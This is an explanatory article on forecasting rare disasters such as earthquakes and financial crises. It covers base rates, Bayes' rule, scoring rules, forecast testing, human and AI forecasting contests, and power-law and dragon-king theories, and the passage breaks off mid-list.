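# Forecasting financial crises, earthquakes and other rare disasters, and the ethics of publishing the forecasts

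## What it means to forecast a rare disaster

Disaster forecasting means estimating where a sudden and very damaging event may happen, how large it may be, and how probable it is within some period. Such events include banking crises, stock-market crashes, great earthquakes, extreme floods, large terrorist attacks and wars. Seismologists, economists, hydrologists and scholars of conflict have built their own methods, with quite different records of success. They disagree about how much anyone can know beforehand, partly because of the evidence and partly because people use one word, usually "prediction", for several different things.

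### Rare events that strike a whole system

Unlike most accidents, a banking crisis or a great earthquake does damage beyond the place where it starts, because it strikes a system whose parts depend on one another. Researchers call this danger systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) collects several definitions of systemic risk. Kaufman and Scott define it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts. The physicist Dirk Helbing defines it as the risk of failures that depend on each other and so cascade through a network. Helbing's definition is more useful for forecasting because it includes how failures spread.

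*An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) uses a thought experiment to show how dependence changes the odds of disaster. In it, 100 ladders each have a one-in-ten chance of falling. If they stand separately, the chance that all of them fall is practically zero (one-tenth to the power of 100). If they are tied together, each ladder is less likely to fall because its neighbours hold it up, but there is a real chance that they all fall at once. Tying them together would reduce the number of falls in most years, so someone who only counted falls would think it an improvement.

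The four main kinds of disaster spread in different ways:

- A banking crisis passes from the first failing banks to others through unpaid debts, shared investments and forced sales, or through depositors who run because they expect others to run. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, describes the result as much broader and costlier than the failures that set it off.
- A great earthquake begins on a small patch of a fault, and the rupture then races across the fault surface, sometimes causing landslides and a tsunami as well.
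- An extreme flood can overwhelm one defence after another and cut the power, roads and clean water of districts that stayed dry, a chain of the kind that PreventionWeb's *Cascading risk* describes.
- A mass attack kills many people at once and disrupts far more. The attacks of 11 September 2001 closed the New York Stock Exchange for the rest of that week.

Whether a large earthquake counts as rare depends on the area considered. The Earth has about 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in an average year, according to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction*. The Nankai Trough, an undersea plate boundary off southern Japan, has had at least nine known great earthquakes since 684, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025). A forecaster who works on one region may have only a handful of cases to learn from, and the next may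 not happen during their career.

### Predictions, forecasts and their errors

A *prediction* states that an event of a given size will happen at a given place and time, and is definite enough to act on as if certain. A *forecast* gives the probability that an event of a given size will happen in a given area and period. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) drew much the same distinction in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, as members of an international commission that the Italian government appointed after an earthquake killed more than 300 people at L'Aquila in 2009. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, note that seismologists generally say "prediction" when the period is a matter of weeks and "forecast" when it is a year or more, while some authors distinguish the terms by certainty and probability instead. Distinguishing them by certainty and probability is more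 useful for deciding how to act. A mayor who trusts a prediction can evacuate the town, but a forecast of 1% leaves the mayor to decide whether that probability is high enough to justify evacuating.

A prediction must also be capable of failing. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, requires a prediction to specify a date and time, a location and a magnitude. According to its *Can you predict earthquakes?* (2025), the statement that a magnitude-4 earthquake will strike somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days is too general to count, because some earthquake will always fit it.

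A *false alarm* is a warning that is not followed by an event. A *miss* is an event that happens without a warning. *Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event. A forecaster can turn probabilities into predictions by choosing a threshold and sounding an alarm whenever the probability rises above it. Jordan and colleagues point out that when the probability is always low, as it typically is for large earthquakes over short periods, a high threshold produces hardly any alarms, so nearly every earthquake is a miss. A low threshold catches more earthquakes but produces a great many false alarms. No threshold keeps both kinds of error low in this case, and an alarm contains less information than the probability it is based on.

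The *base rate* is how often the event happens in an ordinary period, before anyone considers special evidence. *Probability gain* is the forecast probability divided by the base rate, as *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) defines it. In the Italian commission's example, long-term records imply a 0.01% chance of an earthquake in a small area and period, and a run of small earthquakes then raises the chance to 1%, a gain of 100. A newspaper could honestly report either that the chance has risen 100-fold or that there is still a 99% chance the earthquake won't happen.

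A *precursor* is an observable change that precedes an event more often than it would by chance. An earthquake of any size arguably meets this low standard, since a larger one follows nearby within a week about 5% of the time worldwide, according to USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. People usually hope for what the commission calls a diagnostic precursor, a signal that indicates with high probability the place, time and magnitude of a coming earthquake, but nobody has found one.

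### Early warning is not forecasting

Phone alerts that arrive before the shaking are responses to an earthquake already under way, not predictions. USGS's *Earthquake early warning overview* says the agency's ShakeAlert system "detects an earthquake that has already started". A rupturing fault sends out fast primary waves and slower, more destructive secondary waves. Seismometers near the fault detect the start of the rupture, computers estimate its location and magnitude, and the alert travels at close to the speed of light while the damaging waves are still crossing the ground. The warning time ranges from a few seconds to more than a minute, according to PreventionWeb, and people close to the fault get the least.

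That is enough to take cover or slow a train. Robert Matthews of Aston University, writing in the magazine *Significance*, notes that Japan has long used primary waves to cut the power to its bullet trains. He adds that the only reliable precursor anyone has found is the earthquake itself. Early warning avoids the hard part of forecasting because the earthquake has already begun by the time the system acts.

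### Why rarity is hard: Bayes' rule

Before a rare disaster begins, even a good warning sign is usually a false alarm. Suppose that a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening in any given week, or about once in 19 years, and that a sign appears before 90% of these disasters but in only 5% of quiet weeks. When the sign appears, the chance of a disaster is still only about 1.8%, because quiet weeks are so much more common.

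Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance of seeing the sign together with the event by the chance of seeing the sign at all:

P(event, given the sign) = (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.0009 ÷ 0.05085 ≈ 0.018

The answer is about 1.8%. Counting weeks makes the reason plainer. In 100,000 weeks, the numbers come out on average as follows:

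| | Event | No event | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No sign | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| All weeks | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The sign is informative, with a probability gain of almost 18. But quiet weeks outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so false alarms in a small fraction of them still far outnumber correct alarms in a large fraction of the weeks with an event. A town that evacuated at every sign would do so two or three times a year and would be right about once in 21 years.

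The table also contains two different "false alarm rates". The sign appears in 5% of quiet weeks, and 98% of its appearances are false alarms. Luen and Stark use the term for the second figure, which is false alarms divided by all alarms. If a developer quotes the first figure and a mayor takes it for the second, the mayor will think that only 5% of alarms are false.

Even if the sign preceded every event, the chance that an event follows the sign would rise only to about 2%. That chance depends mainly on how often the sign appears when no event follows. To be right half the time, the sign could appear in no more than about 0.09% of quiet weeks, or roughly once in 21 years. Confirming a rate that low would take decades of records. Matthews makes the general point that a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right unless the base rate is higher than the rate of false positives.

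The obvious remedy is to combine signs. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* discusses a proposal by the seismologists Tokuji Utsu and Keiiti Aki to multiply together the gains in probability from separate anomalies. In the example above, a second sign of the same quality would raise the chance from 1.8% to about 24%, but only if the two signs are independent. If heavy rain disturbs both the water level in wells and the gas seeping from the soil, the second reading adds much less than multiplying the gains would suggest.

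Japan's government publishes real figures close to the invented ones. In *南海トラフ地震臨時情報とは*, an explanation of its special bulletins on the Nankai Trough, the Cabinet Office puts the chance of a great earthquake there at about 0.1% in an ordinary week. The chance rises to about 1% in the week after a magnitude-7 earthquake in the area, and to about 10% after a magnitude-8. The office based the two higher figures on worldwide records for 1904 to 2021, in which a great earthquake followed within a week of 19 of 1,529 magnitude-7 earthquakes and 9 of 108 magnitude-8 earthquakes. The 10% estimate therefore depends on nine events, most of them presumably on other plate boundaries. Even if it is exactly right, nine in ten alerts issued after a magnitude-8 earthquake will not be followed by a great earthquake within a week.

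Gains over long-term forecasts can be even larger, up to 1,000 during periods of high seismic activity, according to Jordan (2013) in *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting*. But a tiny probability multiplied by 1,000 is often still small. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) lists achieving a good hit rate without a high rate of false alarms among the main unsolved problems in forecasting large earthquakes.

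### Where, how large, how likely, and when

"Can anyone foresee earthquakes?" is really four questions, and the same goes for the other disasters.

*Where* is often the easiest part to forecast. Small earthquakes trace the faults that can produce large ones, so Jordan and colleagues judge that seismologists can identify the locations of future large earthquakes fairly well, given enough data, though poorly mapped faults have frequently produced surprises. The L'Aquila earthquake struck in a zone that Italy's 2004 hazard map had already rated one of the most dangerous in the country.

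Forecasters can estimate well how earthquake sizes are distributed in a region over the long run, but they are poor at predicting the size of the next earthquake. In an active fault system, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, so there are roughly 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. The largest earthquake that a given fault system can produce is harder to estimate. The size of a particular rupture is harder still, because the evidence suggests that large and small earthquakes begin in much the same way, and that size depends more on how the rupture spreads and stops.

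Building codes and insurance require estimates of *how likely a disaster is over decades*. For the Los Angeles area, the USGS gives a 60% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more within 30 years, and a 31% chance of one of magnitude 7.5 or more. These figures are less certain than they look. In 2025 Japan's Earthquake Research Committee replaced its single 30-year estimate for the Nankai Trough, about 80%, with estimates from two models, "approximately 60-90% or higher" and 20–50%. JST explains that the committee published both because it could not determine which model was scientifically superior.

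Knowing the long-term odds of a disaster can still save many lives. Matthews compares two earthquakes of early 2010: one of magnitude 8.8 in Chile, which killed fewer than 600 people, and a far weaker one in Haiti, which killed well over 100,000. Chile had prepared without knowing when an earthquake would come, though its preparation explains only part of the difference, because the Haitian rupture lay close to a crowded capital.

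Forecasting mostly fails at saying when a disaster will happen. The USGS states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Forecasters can, more modestly, track how the odds change from day to day. A decade-long test of 27 models in California found that such models can reliably describe the next day's pattern of earthquakes, according to Environmental News Network's *New Forecasting Research Could Help Millions Living in Earthquake-prone Regions* (2026). But according to Leila Mizrahi's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting – what is it and how is it done?* (2024), the models now in official use share the limitation that they do not give high probabilities for future large earthquakes.

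A great earthquake can be likely within a generation and still almost certain not to come this week. If the chance is a constant 0.1% a week, the chance of at least one event in the 1,565 weeks of 30 years is 79%, almost exactly the Japanese committee's earlier figure for the Nankai Trough. People easily mistake such a long-term forecast for a prediction of when the earthquake will come.

Finance has the same confusion. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy replied on behalf of a British Academy forum in *The Global Financial Crisis* (2009). They wrote that many people had foreseen the crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. They also thought that each risk might rightly have looked small while the risk to the whole system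 was vast.

Geller, Jackson and colleagues argue in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997) that individual earthquakes are probably inherently unpredictable, because whether a small rupture grows into a large one depends on countless details that nobody can measure. The seismologist Max Wyss thought that conclusion premature in the *Science* exchange *Cannot earthquakes be predicted?* (1997). The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some extreme events arise from a distinct mechanism and may give warning, and several economists find that the kind of financial crisis is partly predictable, even if its date is not. The two sides disagree less about long-term odds than about dates, since Geller and colleagues recommend using statistical estimates over 30 to 100 years to design buildings.

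## How to test forecasts of events that hardly ever happen

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps tried to forecast tornadoes. Usually twice a day, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, he stated whether conditions over the next several hours were favourable for one. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the pooled results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | All |
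|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| All | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

Yet Finley did have skill. Tornadoes appeared in 1.8% of all cases but in 28% of the cases where he forecast them, a probability gain of about 15. Accuracy hides this skill because the 2,680 easy, correct forecasts of no tornado far outnumber all the other cases. The problem gets worse as events get rarer. If a disaster strikes in one week out of a thousand, a forecaster who never predicts it is right 99.9% of the time.

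Two other figures leave out the correct forecasts of no event. The *hit rate* is the share of events that a warning preceded, here 28 ÷ 51, or 55%. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no event followed, here 72 ÷ 100, or 72%. They have to be reported together, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by warning all the time.

People have tried to combine them into one number ever since. Gilbert took the number of hits and the total of hits, misses and false alarms, subtracted from each the hits that random guessing would produce (about two, in Finley's case), and divided the first by the second. Finley scores 0.22. The philosopher Charles Peirce took the hit rate and subtracted the share of quiet periods that had a false alarm, which gives 0.52. Forecasters still use both measures, under later names, and they can disagree widely. Suppose Finley had issued 300 more tornado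 forecasts and caught ten more tornadoes. Peirce's score would rise to 0.61, because the 290 extra false alarms are a small share of the 2,752 quiet periods. Gilbert's would fall to 0.08. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather-research centre, notes that when events are rare Peirce's score approaches the hit rate, so it does little to discourage excessive warnings.

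The choice between the two scores depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where deliberate over-forecasting may be justified. The counts were also uncertain, because Finley wrote that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Scoring probabilities

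Finley's critics scored "favourable for tornadoes" as a flat "yes". Had he said "28%" instead, nobody could have called 72 of those forecasts wrong, and a different kind of score would have been necessary. Two are standard. In both, a lower score is better, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

- Brier score: the average of (f − o)²
- Logarithmic score: the average of −log f when the event happened and −log(1 − f) when it didn't

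Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score treat rare events very differently. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 1.9%. Each is off by 0.9 percentage points, so the Brier score penalises both by the same tiny amount (0.000081 per forecast), even though the first understated the danger tenfold and the second overstated it less than twofold. The logarithmic score penalises the first error more than five times as heavily as the second, which seems closer to what matters when lives depend on the forecast. However, a single event can dominate the average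 logarithmic score, and a forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

Neither rule makes up for a lack of events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates contests between forecasts for thousands of cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, to see how often a score distinguishes the better forecast from the worse one. A contest with 2,000 cells has only two earthquakes on average, and one with 20,000 has 20. Researchers can run this check before looking at real data, and the paper recommends it for any new scoring rule.

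Even in principle, scores cannot fully test forecasts of the very largest events. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast whose extreme tail is wrong. Roughly, a forecaster can change the far tail with almost no effect on the expected score, because so few observations fall there. A model can therefore score very well on ordinary floods and still be badly wrong about a flood high enough to overtop every defence.

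### The Molchan diagram

Seismologists who issue alarms usually test them with a plot described in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2008). It shows n, the share of earthquakes missed, against τ, the share of time, or of space and time together, spent under alarm. With no alarms, τ is 0 and n is 1. As the forecaster lowers the threshold for an alarm, τ grows and n shrinks, until a permanent alarm everywhere brings τ to 1 and n to 0. Random alarms that cover 30% of the time catch about 30% of the earthquakes, so guessing traces a straight diagonal between these two points, and a skilled forecaster's curve falls below it.

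Finley's forecasts appear as a single point on such a diagram. He issued alarms in 3.6% of cases and missed 45% of the tornadoes, while random alarms in the same share of cases would have missed 96%. Dividing his hit rate by τ gives 15.4, the same probability gain as before.

A method can produce a good curve just by raising alarms where earthquakes are already known to be common. If τ measures plain area, an alarm over Japan beats random guessing because Japan has many earthquakes. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes the usual correction, which weights each place by its past rate of earthquakes. Testers can make the comparison harder by using a reference model that also includes the tendency of earthquakes to cluster.

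Small samples distort the diagram too. *ANADEF* (2026), which presents a new earthquake alarm, warns that probability gain becomes extremely large as τ approaches zero. If the only large earthquake in a test falls inside an alarm covering 0.1% of the time, the measured gain is 1,000. The paper also calculates exact confidence intervals for the hit rate, which can be wide. For a method that predicted all three earthquakes in a test, the 95% interval for the true hit rate runs from 29% to 100%.

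### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, newspapers look at who predicted it and rarely examine a forecaster's whole record. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the worst forecaster can rank first when forecasters are judged this way.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know beforehand and a larger random part that nobody could. One forecaster knew the knowable part and forecast it exactly. Another always forecast the long-run average. The third, the "extremist", took the first forecaster's number and added a large constant, and so was nearly always far too high. The table gives their average squared errors, where lower is better:

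| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are about ten times worse than the best forecaster's over all outcomes, but better on the extreme outcomes alone. The highest outcomes are mostly ones where the random part happened to be large. An honest forecast doesn't include that randomness, but the extremist always overestimates by a constant amount, which happens to make up the difference. The same reversal appears when the forecasters give full probability distributions. It disappears when most of the outcome is knowable beforehand, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to foresee. This is a good reason not to treat the fame of economists who predicted the 2008 crisis as strong evidence of skill until someone also counts the crises they predicted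 that never came.

The remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. For example, one can take every year in which an economist called a crash likely and count the crashes. Lerch and colleagues show that keeping all the cases but multiplying the score by a weight that favours extreme outcomes makes a proper score improper, because forecasters then do best by exaggerating the probability of extremes. Statisticians have built weighted scores that avoid this problem, and these rank the three forecasters correctly. In several of the simulations, however, the ordinary logarithmic score, applied to all the data, detected the better forecast at least as well.

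### How many alerts a test needs

Suppose an agency issues three alerts, each time giving a 1% chance of a great earthquake in the following week, against a base rate of 0.1%. If the 1% figure is right and the alerts are independent, the chance that no great earthquake follows any of them is 0.99³, or 97%. Three quiet weeks are therefore very close to what the agency's forecasts implied, though the public may well conclude that the system doesn't work.

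To reject the claim at the usual 5% level, one needs enough alerts without an event that such a run would have less than a 5% chance if the claim were true:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Suppose a forecast gives a 1% chance of an earthquake after each alert. Rejecting that figure at the 5% significance level would take 299 alerts in a row with no earthquake, or about three centuries at one alert a year. The test would show only that 1% is too high. If the true chance were 0.5%, still five times the base rate of 0.1%, 299 quiet alerts in a row would happen about 22% of the time.

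For the same reason, a few quiet weeks do little to expose bad forecasts. If an earthquake is no more likely during an alert than at any other time, the probability of three quiet alert weeks is 99.7%, compared with 97% if the alerts are as good as the agency claims, so three quiet weeks are weak evidence either way. An earthquake during an alert would be much stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely if the agency is right, but even then it would happen in only one alert week in a hundred.

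Testers can get larger samples by pooling many regions or by counting smaller events. Pooling regions assumes that an alert means the same thing off Chile as off Japan. Counting smaller events assumes that a method that forecasts magnitude-5 earthquakes well also forecasts magnitude-8 earthquakes well, which is doubtful if the largest earthquakes arise differently.

### Fitting the past

With so few events, it is easy to find a sign that "predicted" all of them. Suppose a country has had three banking crises, and an economist tests 500 unrelated data series, each of which is "on" in a random fifth of years. Each series has a 1 in 125 chance of being on before all three crises, so on average four of the 500 will be. Those series will look excellent on a Molchan diagram, with no misses and alarms only 20% of the time. But they are no better than guessing, because each has only a one-in-five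 chance of being on before the next crisis.

Real searches are less crude, but a researcher can still adjust the region, the minimum size, the threshold and the allowed delay between sign and event, often without thinking of these as separate attempts. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* argues that nobody can judge the trade-off between hits and false alarms in a proposed earthquake signal unless its developers specify the forecast period, the alarm period and an independent test period. Choosing a forecaster after the event is the same mistake. If 1,000 commentators each pick one of the next ten years at random for a crash, and a crash comes within that decade, about 100 will have named the right year.

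A *prospective test* removes this freedom because it uses only events that happen after the forecast has been fixed and recorded. The scoring rule, the reference model and the data source also need to be fixed in advance. Finley's scoring had problems, but he did record his forecasts before the events, and seismologists now test their models in the same way. Holding back part of the historical record is a weaker substitute, because a researcher who lived through 2008 can't really forget it when building a model to "predict" it. AI systems have the same problem. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) note in *ForecastBench-Sim* that a model may already have learned the answers to historical questions in training, and that its reported cutoff date is not enough to rule this out.

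### What forecasting contests can test

Forecasting contests are prospective by design, and they have produced good evidence about skill on ordinary questions. They have produced very little about disasters.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people to forecast existential risks. Some were specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over a year or two. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*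 that four months of discussion didn't change either group's forecasts much.

Waiting until 2100 won't settle the disagreement either. Superforecasters put the chance of no catastrophe by then at 91% and specialists put it at 80%, so the absence of one would favour the superforecasters only slightly. The organisers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. On these questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

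Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that assumed no change. The institute explains that the rule did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events, which then didn't happen. Gilbert made the same objection to Finley's forecasts. One improbable event did happen when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The specialists' forecast was more accurate, as were their forecasts on three other AI benchmarks. But all four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

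People's estimates of very small probabilities may not be stable enough to score. A reader of the tournament's report pointed out that, in its survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be weaker among the tournament's participants.

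Contests between people and AI systems are more frequent and better controlled. They compare forecasters on the same questions because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* observes, a perfect record means nothing if the questions are like "will the sun rise tomorrow?" In spring 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting website, matched a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer and was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July,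 using a separate benchmark.

These results are strong evidence that the best AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people do, but they don't extend to rare disasters. Typical Metaculus questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Only 63 of the 99 spring questions had yes-or-no answers. Even if each of those had been about an independent event with a 1% chance, there would have been a 53% chance that none happened, in which case a bot that answered "almost certainly not" to everything would have looked excellent.

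Lee and colleagues address the shortage of rare events by simulating them. They ran 15 cities in an open-source version of SimCity, paused them, and replayed each from the same point 1,000 times to find the true odds of fires, floods and other events. This gave them 940 questions about events with a chance of 5% or less. All 24 AI models they tested overestimated the odds, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% for events whose true chance averaged 1.5%. More capable models overestimated less. None did better than answering "5%" every time, although that strategy relies on knowing that all the events are rare.

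Some of that exaggeration may come from the design. Lee and colleagues picked these questions because the true odds were low. Forecasters with imperfect information will tend to guess too high on questions chosen that way, even if they are well calibrated overall. The team also ran most of the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and found that the size of the bias depended on how they asked. Still, the method supplies hundreds of rare events with known odds, which no real-world contest can, though skill at forecasting a simulated city may not carry over to a real fault or banking system.

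## Whether the largest events give warning: power laws, outliers and tipping points

If small and large earthquakes or market falls arise in the same way, the record of small ones is a good guide to how often large ones happen, but probably nothing in the run-up to a large one sets it apart. If some large events have a mechanism of their own, forecasters can't pool them with small ones, but that mechanism may produce signs beforehand. A third possibility is that a whole system drifts towards a threshold and recovers more and more slowly from shocks on the way. Each idea has defenders who apply it to faults, markets, ecosystems and brains, and much of the disagreement is about whether evidence from one of these applies to another.

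### Power laws and the sandpile

In a *power law*, the frequency of events falls as a fixed power of their size, so that very large events are rare but not negligible. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, writes the tail of such a distribution, meaning the part with the largest events, as

P(x) ∝ 1 ÷ x^(1 + μ)

Here P(x) is the probability density at size x, and μ sets how quickly large events become rare. The chance of an event of size x or more is proportional to 1 ÷ x^μ. Sornette puts μ at about 3 for daily moves of the Dow Jones index between 1896 and 2000, so moves at least twice as large are about 8 times rarer. For earthquake energy, μ is about 2/3, so earthquakes with at least twice the energy are about 1.6 times rarer.

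A bell curve falls off far more steeply than a power law. Going from two standard deviations to four makes an outcome about 700 times rarer, and going from four to eight makes it about 50 billion times rarer. Anyone who fits a bell curve to market returns will therefore treat a crash as practically impossible.

The best-known power law in disaster research is the *Gutenberg–Richter law* for earthquakes:

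log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or more, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024) count about one earthquake of magnitude 8 or more worldwide in an average year, and around 150 of magnitude 6 or more, in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*. The law is a power law in energy, because each unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, and 32 to the power of 2/3 is about 10. Each one-unit band of magnitude therefore releases about three times as much energy in total as the band below, with about a tenth as many earthquakes.

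The law is very useful for estimating long-term hazard because it converts the number of magnitude-6 earthquakes, which are common enough to count, into an estimated rate for magnitude 9. But that estimate is sensitive to b, and doubles if b is 0.9 instead of 1. The law must also fail above some magnitude, because faults are finite, and a short record seldom shows what that magnitude is.

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed a reason why so many systems produce power laws, which they called self-organised criticality. They illustrated it with a computer model of a sandpile on a square grid:

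1. Drop one grain on a square chosen at random.
2. If that square now holds four or more grains, it topples: it loses four, and each of its four neighbours gains one.
3. Any neighbour that reaches four topples as well, and so on. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are gone.
4. When every square holds fewer than four grains, the avalanche is over. Drop the next grain.

Grains arrive slowly and leave only at the edges, so the grid fills until many squares are one grain short of toppling. After that, a new grain may do nothing, or it may set off an avalanche of any size up to the whole grid. The avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law. The model reaches this state without being tuned, which is why the state is called "self-organised".

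On a grid of nine squares with three grains on each, a grain dropped on the centre square causes ten topplings and sends 12 grains over the edge. If the four squares beside the centre had held two grains each, the same grain would have caused only one toppling. The first toppling is the same in both cases, and what follows depends on squares the avalanche hasn't reached yet.

Bak and others drew the same conclusion about earthquakes. Sornette, who disagrees, fairly describes their view of a great earthquake as one that "started small ... and did not stop". If so, seismologists cannot tell which small earthquake will become a great one, even by watching the weeks before a rupture or its first moments. Geller and colleagues' pessimism about predicting individual earthquakes rests on much the same idea.

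The sandpile theory gives good reason to expect that prediction will be extremely hard in practice, but it doesn't prove that prediction is impossible. Many different mechanisms produce power laws (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012, *Dragon-kings*), so the Gutenberg–Richter law doesn't establish that the Earth's crust works like the sandpile. And even in the sandpile, someone who knew how many grains lay on every square could calculate the next avalanche exactly. Seismologists are roughly in the position of an observer who can't see the grid, because they can't measure the stress ten kilometres down.

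Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, popularised a related pessimism in *The Black Swan* (2007). Taleb's black swan is an event that lies outside what people expected, has enormous effects, and seems explicable afterwards. Sornette and Ouillon treat this as a popular version of Bak's view of how a physical system behaves, but Taleb's claim is about what observers know, so the same event can be a black swan to one person and not to another. Taleb calls extremes that a power law leads people to expect "grey swans", and a great earthquake on a known fault would be one. He also doubts that anyone can estimate exponents like μ reliably from short records, and recommends building things that survive large shocks rather than trying to forecast them.

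### Dragon-kings

Sornette uses the term *dragon-king* for an extreme event that arises from a different mechanism than smaller events and may therefore be predictable. In *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) present the concept as a direct rebuttal of the black swan idea. They usually attribute dragon-kings to positive feedback that operates only at certain times. For example, investors buy because others are buying, or cracks weaken the surrounding material and cause more cracks.

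The clearest cases come from laboratories. When engineers load a composite material, small cracks give off sounds whose energies follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest crack before it. Sornette's *Predictability of catastrophic events* describes tests on about 50 pressure tanks for the European Ariane rockets, in which a method based on sounds recorded 20% below the bursting stress estimated that stress to within a few per cent. But the same work found that a very uniform material breaks with essentially no warning, so even a catastrophe with its own mechanism may come without precursors.

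Experiments on epilepsy also support this mechanism. Osorio and colleagues gave rats a convulsant drug that strengthens the coupling between neurons. In nine rats on low doses, the energies of seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses, an excess of very large seizures appeared as well. The evidence is fairly strong because the experimenters changed the coupling themselves and saw the distribution change, but it is little help in determining whether a particular fault or market is strongly coupled.

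For markets, the evidence is statistical and concerns *drawdowns*, the total losses from a peak to the next trough, however many days the fall lasts. In a simplified example from Sornette, an index falls by 10% in a day about once in 1,000 trading days, or once in four years. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen once in a billion trading days, or about 4 million years. Crashes of that size have happened many times in recent decades. During a crash, one loss evidently makes further losses more likely, which statistics of single days don't show.

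Anders Johansen and Sornette examined 20 years of drawdowns in the Nasdaq index and found that a single curve described about 99% of them. The rest were much larger, and a statistical test rejected, at the 99.9% confidence level, the hypothesis that they followed the same curve. Across the markets they studied, about two-thirds of such outliers were crashes that followed a bubble. Li and colleagues estimated that extreme drawdowns occur 10 to 100 times as often as the curve for ordinary ones implies. Sornette's group has since built a crash model on this work and sealed some of its forecasts in advance.

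These results do establish that the worst market losses come in runs. They are less convincing as evidence of a separate class of event, for several reasons:

- The curve for ordinary drawdowns was a stretched exponential, which falls off faster than a power law. Some of the outliers might be ordinary members of a distribution with a fatter tail.
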